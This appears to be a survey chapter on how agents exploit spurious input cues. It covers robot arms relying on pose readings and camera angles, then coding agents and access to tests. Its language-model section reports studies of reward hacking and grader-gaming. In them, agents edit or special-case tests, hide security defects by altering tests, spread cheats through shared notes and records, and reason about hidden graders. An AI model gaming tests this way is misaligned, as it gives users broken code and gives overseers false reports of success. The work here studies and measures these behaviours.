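Many robot arms now learn by imitation from camera images and a reading of the arm's own pose. The pose is the hand's position and orientation, or the angles of the joints, and usually how far the gripper is open. These precise numbers help with fine control. But if every demonstration takes place at the same table, they also predict the expert's next movement, and a policy can learn which movement follows which pose while hardly using the images. This resembles the copycat problem, except that the cue is where the arm is instead of what it has just done.

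Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Do You Need Proprioceptive States in Visuomotor Policies?*, removed the arm's pose from the input altogether. Nine of the paper's thirteen authors list an affiliation with Spirit AI, a robotics company, and both lead authors did the work as interns there. The company has an interest in the result because the paper presents the method as a way to cut the cost of training data.

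### Picking up a pen at three table heights

The researchers started from π0, a large pretrained robot policy that takes images and a written instruction. They trained it further on 300 demonstrations of picking up a pen and putting it in a holder, all at a table 80 cm high. They then ran 30 trials at each of three table heights. The table shows the number of successes.

| Pose input | Wrist cameras | 80 cm | 72 cm | 90 cm |
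|---|---|---|---|---|
| True pose | One normal | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Pose shifted to match the table | One normal | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Pose with random noise in the height | One normal | 30 | 24 | 11 |
| None | One normal | 30 | 30 | 17 |
| None | Two wide-angle | 30 | 30 | 29 |

A test at the training height would have shown no difference between these policies. At the other heights, the policy with the true pose never succeeded.

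The policy failed at the 90-cm table because the pose reading was unfamiliar. Shifting the reading to match the table means subtracting 10 cm from the hand's reported height, which gives the policy the number it would have had at the same point above the table in training. This change raised success from 0 to 30 out of 30 with the same table and cameras, so the images at the new height must have been good enough to work from, and the arm must have been able to reach. Shifting the reading isn't much of a remedy, though, because someone has to measure the table and correct the software.

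Adding noise of up to 5 cm to the height reading during training made it less reliable, and the policy depended on it less. Varying the table's height helped surprisingly little. A policy that received the pose and trained on 30 demonstrations at each centimetre from 75 to 84 cm succeeded in only 12% of trials at 72 and 90 cm, which are both outside that range. The policy may have learned what to do at the heights it had seen without learning that height doesn't matter.

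The success counts don't show what the arm did when it failed. It may have reached for where the pen used to be, or it may have stalled. This looks like a capability failure caused by a spurious cue, and it is weak evidence about the policy's goal.

### Why the actions have to be relative

Zhao and colleagues set two conditions for removing the pose. One is that the policy must give each action as a change in the hand's position and orientation, such as "3 cm down". They also trained policies without pose input that used three other kinds of action: absolute hand positions, absolute joint angles and changes in joint angles. All four kinds of policy succeeded every time in the training set-up. The policies using relative hand movements also succeeded in 98% of trials with the table at a new height and 58% with the pen holder moved sideways. The other three kinds failed every trial in both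 tests.

Absolute positions fail because they make the output depend on table height again. Suppose the policy has learned to move the hand to a height of 82 cm whenever it gets a certain view from the wrist. At a 90-cm table the view is the same, but the target is inside the table.

Changes in joint angles fail for a less obvious reason, which is that their effect depends on the arm's current angles:

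Δp = f(Δθ, θ)

Here Δp is the hand's movement, Δθ is the change in the joint angles and θ is their current value. When a 60 cm arm that pivots at one end is horizontal, turning it by 0.1 radians raises the tip by 6 cm. When the arm already points 60 degrees upward, the same turn raises the tip by less than 3 cm. A policy that sees only the wrist image can't observe θ, so it can't choose the right turn. The rotated view in *Simple Zelda* avoided a similar mismatch by measuring actions relative to the character's heading.

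### Why the cameras have to show the whole task

The other condition is that the cameras show everything the task requires. Without the arm's pose, a policy needs the pen holder in view, whereas one given the pose can move towards a memorized location. The holder is sometimes outside the view of a normal wrist camera, which covers 87 by 58 degrees. The researchers therefore mounted two cameras with views of 120 by 120 degrees, one above the hand and one below it.

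They compared several camera set-ups, all without pose input. The sideways test moved the holder by 5 or 10 cm.

| Cameras | New table heights | Holder moved sideways |
|---|---|---|
| Overhead only | 22% | 13% |
| Overhead and one normal wrist camera | 87% | 27% |
| Overhead and two normal wrist cameras | 92% | 40% |
| Overhead and one wide-angle wrist camera | 92% | 50% |
| Overhead and two wide-angle wrist cameras | 98% | 58% |
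| Two wide-angle wrist cameras only | 100% | 100% |

The 87% doesn't match the earlier pen results, where what appears to be the same set-up succeeded in 47 of 60 trials (78%), so differences of that size between rows mean little. Removing the overhead camera has a much larger effect, which grew in harder tests. Success rose from 0% with the overhead camera to 100% without it at a table height of 100 cm, from 47% to 87% with a holder twice as tall, and from 0% to 80% with the holder moved by 20 cm.

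Zhao and colleagues explain that moving the table or the holder makes the overhead picture unfamiliar, while a wrist camera moves with the hand and can still get the view it had in training. Another possible explanation is that an overhead camera shows where the arm is in the room, which restores some of the information the designer removed by withholding the arm's pose. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

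### Earlier evidence for cameras on the hand

Researchers knew the advantage of a wrist camera before anyone combined one with withholding the arm's position. Hsu, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Vision-Based Manipulators Need to Also See from Their Hands*, trained a real arm to pick up a sponge, using 360 demonstrations and either a wrist camera or a fixed camera. Both policies succeeded 85% of the time in the training set-up. Across ten changes in table height, surrounding objects and table texture, the wrist-camera policy succeeded 52% of the time on average and the fixed-camera policy 20%. When the table was raised by 5 cm, the wrist-camera policy succeeded 65% of the time and the fixed-camera policy 0%.

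Both of these policies received the hand's position, which is hard to reconcile with a general claim that pose input ruins generalisation. π0 with a wrist camera and the pose scored 0 out of 60, but Hsu and colleagues tested smaller changes in height, and they varied the gripper's starting position in training, which may have made the pose less useful as a cue. The harm from including the pose probably depends on how closely it predicted the action in the demonstrations.

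Hsu and colleagues also found that the narrower view hurt performance in two simulated tasks learned from reward. In both, the target lay to the left or right of the gripper, outside the wrist camera's view. Agents with only that camera did worse than agents with the fixed one, both in training and in the test. In one of the tasks, the agent eventually had some success when it learned to "zoom out" to see more.

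Giving the agent both cameras solved the visibility problem but sometimes reduced success in new positions. Across six tasks, the average success rate in new positions was 70% with the wrist camera, 56% with the fixed camera and 67% with both. The best result, 84%, came from keeping both and penalising the network for how much information it took from the fixed camera, which discouraged the agent from using that camera but still let it do so when necessary.

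### Folding shirts and opening a refrigerator

For two harder tasks, Zhao and colleagues had to use normal wrist cameras because the wide-angle pair didn't fit the robots. One robot folded a shirt with two arms and was tested with one or both arms moved sideways by 15 cm. Removing the pose raised its success rate from 18.3% to 83.4%. The other robot, which also moved its torso and legs, opened a refrigerator, took out a bottle and closed the door. When the refrigerator was moved by up to 10 cm, removing the pose raised the success rate from 11.7% to 78.4%.

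The pen result also held for two other kinds of policy, whose success at new table heights rose from 0% to 93% for one and 87% for the other. But the image-only policies relied on spurious cues of their own. They could need more training when the robot and table were moved to a new background, and when a task needed only one arm, the idle arm occasionally moved because its camera showed something unfamiliar.

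Other researchers have since used this design. *Rethinking Camera Choice* (2026), a study of fisheye wrist cameras, leaves out the arm's pose and uses relative actions so that its policies have to locate objects by sight.

### Carrying on with an empty gripper

*ReViP* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a policy goes back for an object it has failed to grasp. The experiment made a real arm close its gripper too early, just short of a cup. The pose reading then suggested that the arm was holding the cup, while the cameras showed that it wasn't. π0 carried on to the place where the cup should go in 46 of 50 trials when it received the pose reading. When the reading was set to zero, it did so in 17 of 50 and went back for the cup in the other 33.

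This test separates the two explanations better than changing the table height does, because the arm keeps its skills and the two inputs call for different behaviour. It still doesn't establish a proxy goal, because a policy whose goal is to get the cup in the box, and which treats a closed gripper as a sign of success, would also carry on, at least until it saw the empty box.

Removing the pose cut success in ordinary trials from 70% to 40%. The arm's joint-angle actions may explain part of the drop, since Zhao and colleagues had already found that policies using such actions generalise badly without the pose. If Li and colleagues zeroed the pose reading only after training, the unfamiliar input may also have contributed.

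Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When would Vision-Proprioception Policies Fail in Robotic Manipulation?*, studied when during a task the pose hurts performance. Their policies with images and pose did 15.8% worse than policies with images alone. In a simulated assembly task, they let an image-only policy control the arm but replaced its actions for ten steps with those of a policy that also had the pose. The replacement made little difference during a steady movement but noticeably lowered performance when the arm had to locate its next target.

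Their explanation is about training speed. The network combines a contribution from the images with one from the pose, and both learn from the same remaining error. The pose is easier to use, so it soon accounts for most of the expert's action, and little error is left to train the visual part. In Hermann and colleagues' terms, the pose wins by availability. Lu and colleagues keep the pose but slow its learning at the moments that call for sight:

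pose update = λ(1 − ρ) × ordinary update

Here ρ is the estimated probability that the arm is changing from one movement to another, and λ sets how strongly ρ slows the pose network's learning. With λ = 1 and ρ = 0.9, the network learns at a tenth of its usual rate. Policies trained this way did better than image-only ones, so the pose contained useful information that a complete mask would have removed.

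### When an arm needs its pose

Results on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks with little change between training and test, disagree sharply. Zhao and colleagues found that removing the pose left π0's average success about the same (94.5%, against 93.8% with the pose). Li and colleagues saw a modest drop, from 94.2% to 90.5%. In *Let It Be Simple* (2026), a policy without the pose succeeded in 34%, 18%, 44% and 2% of trials on the benchmark's four groups of tasks. It had matched recorded demonstrations as accurately as the policy with the pose, so once again the failure appeared only when the policy controlled the robot. All three tests used the same benchmark, so whether an arm needs its pose must also depend on the policy or its training.

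In *How Should Vision-Language-Action Models Use Proprioceptive State?*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) made the most careful comparison. They trained one policy, π0.5, with and without the pose on 45 simulated kitchen tasks, using relative hand movements and three cameras. Success was 54.6% without the pose and 55.7% to 57.7% with it, depending on where the pose entered the network. Only the largest gain was statistically distinguishable from zero.

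On longer tasks with two or three stages, the pose mattered more. Policies succeeded 28.4% of the time without it and 39.0% with the last eight readings. When the researchers replaced all eight readings with copies of the current one, success was 30.8%, so most of the benefit came from information about how the arm had been moving. Much longer histories made performance worse. Zhao, Chen and colleagues didn't test for the spatial shortcut, so policies that gain from the pose may still fail at new table heights.

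The pose also helps when a camera fails. *Blackout vs. Freeze* (2026) reports that when the scene camera went black, removing the pose cut success from 23.3% to 12.7% for π0.5 and from 44.7% to 32.7% for GR00T, another large robot policy. The pose helped much less when the camera kept sending an old picture. In a test where the wrist camera went black, π0.5 failed with or without the pose, but its movements were riskier without it. The arm typically came within 0.4 degrees of a joint's limit without the pose, compared with nearly 10 degrees with it.

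One compromise is to control where the pose enters the network. *Register-Routed Delayed Fusion* (2026) keeps the pose out of the early visual layers, so it can't affect how they process the images, and supplies it directly to the part that generates actions. This reduced the pose's influence on the actions relative to the images' influence, but did not eliminate it.

### A starting pose that decides which hand to use

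Deleting the pose reading doesn't hide the pose if the arms are in a camera's view. Jung and Park (2026), in *Policy-Induced Hand Priors in Humanoid Dual-Arm Manipulation*, studied a simulated humanoid that had to pick up an apple on its left or right. From one starting pose, it repeatedly favoured its right hand, even when the apple was on the left.

To measure this, they compared how much the policy moved each side early in a trial. Their score H runs from −1 (only the left side moves) to +1 (only the right). From the average scores with the apple on the left, μ_L, and on the right, μ_R, they calculated

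bias = (μ_L + μ_R)/2

responsiveness = (μ_R − μ_L)/2

If a robot scored 0.5 with the apple on the left and 0.7 with it on the right, its bias would be 0.6 and its responsiveness only 0.1, so its choice of hand would depend more on a fixed preference for one hand than on the apple's position.

Swapping the values of a few arm joints between two starting poses changed the preferred hand. This shows that the arm's configuration was a cause, but the swap changed both the pose reading and the camera images of the arms, so hiding only the pose reading might not have helped.

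Changing the training data made the robot much more robust. An earlier set had used two starting poses, each paired with a particular apple position, so the robot could pick the correct hand from the pose alone. A new set of about the same size used eight poses and put the apple on both sides for each. Adding training poses near one starting pose where the robot did poorly raised its success rate there from 30% to 75%.

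### Following the camera angle and ignoring the instruction

Robot policies can learn to use the camera's position as a cue. Generalist robot policies learn from many collections of demonstrations, and each collection tends to have its own room, camera angle and tasks. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) told three such policies to put a spoon on a towel in a simulated scene. All three instead reached for a can of Coke, which was part of a task that appeared only in a different collection.

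The researchers reproduced the problem with a real arm. They trained π0 on one task filmed from viewpoint A and another filmed from viewpoint B, then asked for the second task from viewpoint A. The arm often did the first task, following the camera angle instead of the instruction. This is closer to goal misgeneralization than the pen failure was, because the arm competently does something it wasn't asked to do.

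Xing and colleagues measure the link between tasks and viewpoints with normalised mutual information, which is 0 when they are unrelated and 1 when each determines the other. For two equally large collections that share no tasks or viewpoints, it is

4/(C + 4)

where C adds up the variety of tasks and viewpoints inside the two collections, in bits. With one task and one viewpoint in each, C is 0 and the link is complete. With four of each, evenly mixed, C is 8 and the measure falls to a third. Even then, the viewpoint still reveals which collection a scene belongs to, and so which four tasks are possible. Only an overlap between the collections removes that clue.

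The researchers created an overlap by adding demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both viewpoints. The original two tasks kept their own viewpoints. The human-scored share of shortcut behaviour fell from 0.6 to 0, and success on the unfamiliar combinations rose from 20% to 75%. Using software to generate each scene from the other viewpoint also helped, with a shortcut score of 0.15 and 55% success.

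Adding viewpoints made results worse when no two tasks shared one. In a simulated test, the researchers increased the number of viewpoints from two to ten in this way, and success on new combinations fell to zero because each added viewpoint was another reliable clue to the task.

A designer can't delete the camera angle as easily as a pose reading, because the same pixels also show the objects. A wrist camera might weaken the cue because its view moves with the hand, but it would still show the table and background, which can identify a collection just as well.

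## Language-model agents: hiding the tests and other cues

Language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, can work as agents that write software. A coding agent reads a task description, opens files, runs commands and edits a program until it submits its work. Its observation is the text of the description, the files, the test results and any messages from people or other agents. The grader is usually a set of unit tests, which are short programs that run the code on chosen inputs and compare its output with expected values.

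Hiding the tests from a coding agent is much like covering the scoreboard in *Sonic*. The designer wants code that does what the description asks, but an agent can also pass the tests by fitting its code to those particular tests or by changing them.

### Tasks that only a cheat can pass

Honest code normally passes the tests too, so a pass doesn't show whether the agent solved the task or cheated. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) distinguishes the two by making the tests contradict the task description. It uses 349 repair tasks from real software projects and 103 self-contained programming problems. Each task has one version with a single wrong expected value and another with an added check that contradicts an existing one. The instructions told agents not to modify the tests and to stop and explain if a test was flawed, so any pass counts as cheating.

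The researchers tested eight models: GPT-5, o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1 from OpenAI, Claude Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 3.7 from Anthropic, and Qwen3-Coder. On average, the models cheated on 38% of repair tasks with contradictory checks. GPT-5 cheated on 54% of them, Opus 4.1 on 50% and o3 on 49%, while GPT-4.1 seldom cheated. When a single value was wrong, GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the repair tasks but only 2.9% of the self-contained problems.

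The Claude models and Qwen3-Coder cheated mostly by editing the tests, while GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of methods, including writing code that checked for a tested input.

### Visible, read-only and hidden tests

Zhong and colleagues then varied access to the tests on the repair tasks. Hiding the tests cut successful cheating to nearly zero, but agents also did worse on the original, solvable tasks. This is probably because tests often specify details that a description leaves open, such as the exact form of an error message. Making the tests read-only restored performance on the original tasks and stopped agents from editing the tests. This worked well for Opus 4.1, but it couldn't stop a model from fitting its code to tests it could still read.

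The result for hidden tests is weak evidence of the models' inclinations. An agent that can't see the wrong value has almost no way to produce it, so it should score near zero whether or not it is inclined to cheat. Likewise, the pruned *Pong* agent was bound to pass the hidden-opponent test if it could play at all.

For some models, a designer can prevent most of the cheating while leaving the tests in view, which avoids the drawbacks of hiding them. On self-contained problems with contradictory checks, stricter instructions cut GPT-5's cheating from 92% to 1% and o3's from over 85% to 33%, without significantly lowering performance on the original problems. On the repair tasks, Zhong and colleagues let models stop and flag a task for a person. This cut GPT-5's cheating from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but Opus 4.1's changed much less.

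Another option is to show the agent some tests and hide others. *SpecBench* (2026) uses visible tests for individual features and hidden tests for combinations of those features, and measures the gap between their pass rates. Every model could pass nearly all the visible tests, so those tests alone no longer distinguished good work from bad.

A gap between visible and hidden test scores doesn't prove cheating, though, because, as *Countdown-Code* (2026) points out, honest code can pass the visible tests and fail the hidden ones. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) found that hidden tests added very little to what another language model could detect by judging the code.

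### Newer models and the notes they keep

Cheating is still common enough in 2026 to distort measurements. The evaluator METR (2026) estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long humans take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate was about 11 hours when METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success.

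In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) ran newer Claude models on the repair tasks with contradictory checks. Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 cheated on 28% to 30% of the tasks, and Fable 5 on 18%. These rates are lower than Opus 4.1's 50%, but the set-ups differed. Liang and colleagues didn't vary access to the tests, so the evidence on hiding tests still comes mainly from 2025 models.

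They varied the agent's history instead. Each model first kept notes while completing ten honest maintenance jobs. In these jobs, the code was right and the test was out of date, so updating the test was the correct repair. When the models received their notes in a new session, Opus 4.8's cheating rate rose from 29% to 74%. The rate rose by 19 percentage points for Opus 4.7, 16 for Sonnet 5 and 4 for Sonnet 4.6, and barely changed for Fable 5.

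The form of the history also mattered. In another set of tasks, the test was right and the code had a defect, often one affecting security. Sonnet 5 altered the test to hide the defect in 82% of runs when given its own notes from earlier work, but in only 1% when given the full transcript of that work and 3% with no memory. A transcript retains the circumstances that made the earlier repair correct, which a note such as "when a test disagrees, update the test" leaves out. For Sonnet 4.6, however, transcripts also raised the rate, from 11% to 45%.

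### How cheating spreads through a shared record

Agents that work in teams can also read one another's submissions. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments on how this affects them, with 20,111 agents and problems from ImpossibleBench. Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, which cheated 7% of the time when working alone.

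Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of submissions, each labelled as accepted or rejected. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Because these cheats came from live teammates, part of the difference could arise from some problems being easier to cheat on. Vaid ruled this out as the main explanation by planting records. A single planted cheat, labelled as accepted, raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% for gpt-5.6-luna and from 9% to 86% for the older GPT-4.1.

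The next table shows how gpt-5.6-luna responded to different records. The rows come from separate experiments, so small differences mean little.

| What the agent could read | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Empty record | 6% |
| Empty record, and a sentence stating that code passing the visible tests is accepted | 44% |
| A teammate's cheat, with the label "accepted" and the sentence | 96% |
| The same record without labels | 88% |
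| The same record without the sentence | 81% |
| A teammate's cheat, with neither labels nor the sentence | 64% |
| A teammate's cheat with neither, and an honest teammate's warning | 21% |

Vaid favors the explanation that agents treat acceptance of a cheat as permission. The second row supports this, since those agents saw no cheat to copy. But a teammate's cheat also shows agents a method that works, which may be why most still cheated without any sign of acceptance. Marking the cheat as rejected didn't eliminate cheating. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 34% of the agents that then saw them still cheated.

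A designer could remove cheats from the record, though Vaid leaves open whether removing rejected cheats would stop the spread. Cutting off all communication would also remove the warnings, which helped a good deal. Honest failures can also be a harmful cue. In another experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, compared with none of those that saw an empty record.

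Accepted cheats influenced the agents mostly through the text they could read. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. When a new agent received only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. The model's weights never changed, so starting a new conversation removed most of the effect. The notes in the study by Liang and colleagues were more harmful, perhaps because they recorded a procedure built up over ten jobs.

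A cheat has also spread this way when no one planted it. The newsletter Import AI (2026) describes a Google DeepMind study in which 100 agents worked on 71 open mathematical problems. They had correctly solved 37 when one agent found a flaw in the automatic grader. The exploit spread through their shared library, and within 27 minutes the agents had used it to get credit for the other 34.

Models respond very differently. Claude Opus 5.5, the only Anthropic model Vaid tested, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

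### Removing an opportunity or changing what a model learns

These experiments changed what models could see after training. Hiding a test at that stage removes an opportunity to cheat but does not change the model, which may well cheat again once it can see the test. Hiding tests during training might also change what the model learns to pursue.

Suppose an agent in training can solve 60 of 100 tasks honestly and can pass the visible tests for the other 40 by cheating. Cheating raises its reward from 60 to 100, so training favours it. This is a flaw in the reward rather than goal misgeneralization. If the tests are hidden and the agent can't tamper with them, fitting code to particular tests earns nothing, so training doesn't encourage it. But an agent that tries to satisfy whatever grades its work now earns the same 60 as one that tries to follow the task description. Hiding the tests therefore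 removes the incentive to cheat but doesn't determine which of these two goals the agent learns.

Few published experiments compare language models trained with and without such a cue. The closest is *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025), which trained small models on mathematics problems. It trained one version of Qwen2.5-3B with a hint in the prompt and another without. The version trained with the hint learned to copy it and failed when the researchers removed or replaced it. That model resembles the imitation driver that relied on the brake light, and the result shows that a visible cue can change what a language model learns. It is weaker evidence about goals, because a model with the goal of answering correctly could also rely on a hint that had always been correct.

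*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) also trains models on coding problems with and without a loophole. However, closing a loophole changes which behaviour earns reward, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of what the model sees.

Such comparisons are scarce, perhaps because researchers who study cheating usually want it to happen. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) lets a model alter its evaluator during training, but notes that restricting the model's permissions would generally be simpler than the remedy it studies. Leaving a loophole open may not be enough to produce cheating. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that Qwen models learned to exploit flaws very slowly unless the prompt asked them to look for some. An experiment that hides the tests during training would therefore need a model that does learn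 to cheat when the tests are visible.

In larger-scale training, the Qwen Team (2026), in *The Verification Horizon*, removed later changes from the project histories its coding agents could read, since these might reveal the answer, and cut network access where a task didn't need it. Agents still searched the histories in 21% of training runs, but those runs succeeded slightly less often than average. Agents retrieved a finished solution from elsewhere in 4% of runs, and those runs succeeded 72% of the time, compared with 60% overall. These are correlations, and agents may search more when a task is hard. The team also had no comparison with the leaks left in place, so the figures can't show how much the restrictions changed what the agents learned.

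The team then added a monitor that penalised suspicious behaviour during training. On three benchmarks, the average share of runs that passed using a detected shortcut fell from 28.6% to 0.6%, and the share that passed without one rose from 40.2% to 60.5%. The same kind of monitor was used to penalise shortcuts and to measure them, so some of the improvement could come from shortcuts it didn't detect.

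### Guessing what a hidden test checks

A capable model can infer that its code will probably be tested, even when the tests are hidden. Its training data describes benchmarks and automatic grading, and its coding work was regularly graded during training. It can also predict much of what a test will check, because a sensible test follows from the task description. This is mostly harmless, since the obvious way to pass such a test is to do what the description asks. It becomes a problem when the model predicts what the grader will fail to check or what the grader rewards beyond the task.

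OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) reports this kind of reasoning in versions of o3 from before its safety training. On an impossible coding task, one version considered whether "hidden tests" would run after submission and catch its workaround. As reinforcement learning continued, the model reasoned more about grading and more often searched its files for a grader it assumed was there. Successful cheating in training remained rare, so the reasoning alone doesn't show that the model had learned to cheat.

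Models can also learn a hidden test from their training data. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes a music task whose hidden test checks four vocal ranges that the instructions never mention. When researchers prompted the model Kimi-K3.1-Pro to list its instructions, it listed all four ranges. As with the character's drawing in the rotated *Zelda* view, the designer had hidden the information in one place but left it available in another, here the model's weights.

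Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues tested whether such beliefs affect what a model does. For *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), they made two copies of a model and trained them further on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards a certain coding style, f, and another authority, such as the developer, prefers the opposite style. The other copy's documents reverse these preferences. Both copies then do the same tasks, and the researchers calculate

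grader gap = (share of f when the grader rewards f) − (share of f when the grader rewards the opposite)

If 80% of the first copy's programs and 30% of the second's use style f, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that follows the other authority would have a negative gap.

In versions of o3 before safety training, the gap grew as reinforcement learning progressed. The later version's honesty also depended much more on whether it believed the grader rewarded honesty or finishing the task. As a check, the researchers measured a model that others had trained to cheat. Its gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model. The method distinguishes following the grader from following the developer, which counting passed tests can't do, but it doesn't show whether a model values the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else.

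Some of this behaviour depends on a removable cue. In one test, a user asked for a random odd number, and a stray block of text in the prompt indicated that the grader rewarded even numbers. The model answered 4. Deleting the block would presumably have prevented that answer. But in the main experiment, the models had learned the grader's preferences in training, so hiding parts of the prompt would not have removed that knowledge.

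## Choosing what to hide when the proxy is unknown

In most of these experiments, the researchers already suspected a particular proxy. They moved the coin because they doubted that agents were seeking it, and a person read the *Pong* agent's decision tree before deleting the opponent. A designer who doesn't know the proxy needs another way to decide what to hide. Some methods start from what the task requires, while others train agents on different inputs and keep the inputs that work best.

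### When an input is worth having

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey et al., 2021) starts from the task and draws it as a causal influence diagram, a graph whose arrows show what influences what. One node is the agent's decision, D, and another is the utility, U, that the agent maximises. The remaining nodes are facts about the world. An arrow from a fact into D means the agent observes that fact before it decides.

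A fact X has value of information if observing it would let the agent earn more, given everything else it observes:

V*(X observed) > V*(X hidden)

Here V* is the highest expected utility that any policy can reach. The diagram alone is sometimes enough to rule this out. For a fact that the decision doesn't influence, the test is whether

X ⊥ U | D and the agent's other observations

An observation X has no value of information if someone who knows the decision and the other observations learns nothing more about the utility U from it. To check this, the designer traces every path between X and U, ignoring the direction of the arrows. A known node blocks a path unless two of the path's arrows meet head to head there. When they do, the node blocks the path only if neither it nor anything it influences is known. If every path is blocked, X meets the condition.

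In a three-node example, X is the position of a box, D is the direction a robot drives, and U is whether it reaches the box. The arrows are X → D, D → U and X → U. Nothing blocks the direct arrow from X to U, so the position of the box can be worth knowing. If X is instead the colour of the ceiling, there is no direct arrow and D blocks the only path, X → D → U, so the colour is not worth knowing.

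Adding the lamp that always stands beside the box creates another path:

lamp ← box → U

A robot that observes the box doesn't need the lamp, because the box blocks this path. If the designer hides the box, the path opens and the lamp becomes valuable, so hiding the wrong input can turn a useless cue into the best one available.

Everitt and colleagues prove that no stricter test is possible from the diagram alone, since whenever a path is open, some set of numbers consistent with the diagram makes X valuable. But the diagram can't show how valuable X is, and the designer has to know which arrows belong in it. Everitt and colleagues note that many arrows follow directly from how the designer built the agent and its objective.

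### Why a network uses inputs it doesn't need

At least one optimal policy ignores every input that fails this test, but other optimal policies may still use such inputs. For example, if the lamp stands beside the box in every training room, following the lamp is also optimal in those rooms. A trained network's policy may also not be optimal.

An extra input can't lower the best achievable reward, because an agent could always ignore it. When extra inputs make trained agents worse, the cause must be the training. *Investigating the Impact of Observation Space Design Choices* (Hamilton, Dunlap and Hobbs, 2025) reports a clear case of this among 110 agents that learned to fly a small simulated spacecraft around a larger one and inspect 99 points on its surface. Every agent received its position and velocity. Some also received a count of the points inspected, the angle of the sun, or the direction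 of the nearest cluster of uninspected points. The table shows averages for ten agents with each combination of inputs, leaving out the best and worst quarters. Fuel use is measured as the total change in velocity.

| Extra sensors | Inspected all points | Fuel use (m/s) | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 13.6 | 8.00 |
| Count | 4% | 56.3 | 3.26 |
| Sun | 16% | 8.2 | 7.55 |
| Direction | 58% | 9.5 | 8.21 |
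| Count and sun | 0% | 52.8 | 3.22 |
| Count and direction | 28% | 4.8 | 8.70 |
| Sun and direction | 71% | 3.2 | 9.32 |
| All three | 48% | 5.2 | 8.98 |

Adding the count lowered the success rate whichever other sensors the agent had. With only the count, agents' episodes usually ended well before the time limit with points left to inspect, so the agents must have crashed or flown out of range. Hamilton and colleagues don't explain why the count had this effect.

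The results also show that testing inputs one at a time can mislead. The sun's angle reduced the reward when it was the only extra sensor, but raised it from 8.21 to 9.32 for agents that also had the direction sensor. The best choice also depends on the measure. Agents with no extra sensors finished the inspection most often, but those with both sensors earned more because they used about a quarter as much fuel.

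The reference frame hardly affected the success rate, which stayed between 63% and 74% whether the researchers measured positions from the large spacecraft, from the agent, or from a mixture of the two. Relative coordinates made a large difference in the Atari games that Derstroff and colleagues studied, but the alternative there was to measure positions from a fixed corner of the screen. In the spacecraft task, the agent's position was already relative to the object it had to inspect, so changing the frame mostly meant reversing some signs, which a network learns easily. Hamilton and colleagues expect a larger effect if the agent also has to control its rotation.

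These agents faced the same kind of episode in training and in the test, so the study measures capability and can't show whether any sensor encouraged a proxy goal.

### Adding inputs and scrambling them

In *Observation Space Matters*, Kim and Ha (2020) automated the search for useful inputs in four simulated control tasks. Their algorithm first trains an agent on basic sensor readings. It then adds a group of related inputs, such as signals that a foot is touching the ground, and trains a new agent. It keeps the group if the new agent scores higher.

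Each time a group gets in, another test looks for individual inputs to remove. The algorithm trains an agent while randomly blanking some of its inputs, a technique called dropout, so that the agent doesn't depend too heavily on any one of them. It then replaces one input at a time with random values from that input's usual range and measures

change = (score with the input scrambled − ordinary score) / ordinary score

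A large drop marks the input as important. If the score stays the same or rises, the algorithm deletes the input.

On three of the tasks, agents with the selected inputs learned at least as fast as agents with the benchmark's standard inputs. On the fourth, which involves a running robot called HalfCheetah, the search failed to find the best set.

The scrambling test gave contradictory results for an input the researchers knew was harmful. They gave a one-legged robot its horizontal position, which is irrelevant to hopping and slows learning. At a dropout rate of 10%, scrambling the position raised the score from 1,051 to 1,451, correctly indicating that the input should be removed. At 1%, scrambling lowered the score from 2,685 to 983, which made the position look essential. The test measures how much one trained agent relies on an input, and an agent can rely heavily on something the task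 doesn't require.

The test could fail in the opposite direction in CoinRun. When Shah and colleagues made the coin invisible, the trained agent earned nearly the same reward. A search that deletes whatever the agent doesn't need would delete the coin, the one object the designer wanted the agent to seek.

Learning speed is also a poor guide to what to hide. The *Sonic* agents learned well with a timer in view, and the timer was part of what they memorised. Kim and Ha saw no noticeable effect on learning when they added a frame counter to the robot's input, but that does not show that the counter was harmless.

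Designers still choose what an agent observes by training reward. *A Reinforcement Learning Approach to Space-Filling Input Design for Nonlinear System Identification* (2026) trains an agent to explore the behaviour of an unknown system, and selects the agent's observations by comparing the training reward reached with several candidate sets.

### Limiting how much the agent takes in

A bottleneck limits how much information an agent can use, and training determines what the agent keeps. In *Neuroevolution of Self-Interpretable Agents*, Tang, Nguyen and Ha (2020) divided each image into 529 overlapping patches and let the agent keep only ten. An attention network compares the patches, and each patch divides a fixed amount of attention among all of them. The ten patches that receive the most attention pass through, and a small network chooses the action from their positions alone. Gradient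 descent can't easily handle this hard cut-off, so the researchers trained the agent with an evolutionary algorithm, which varies the agent's weights and favours the versions that score best.

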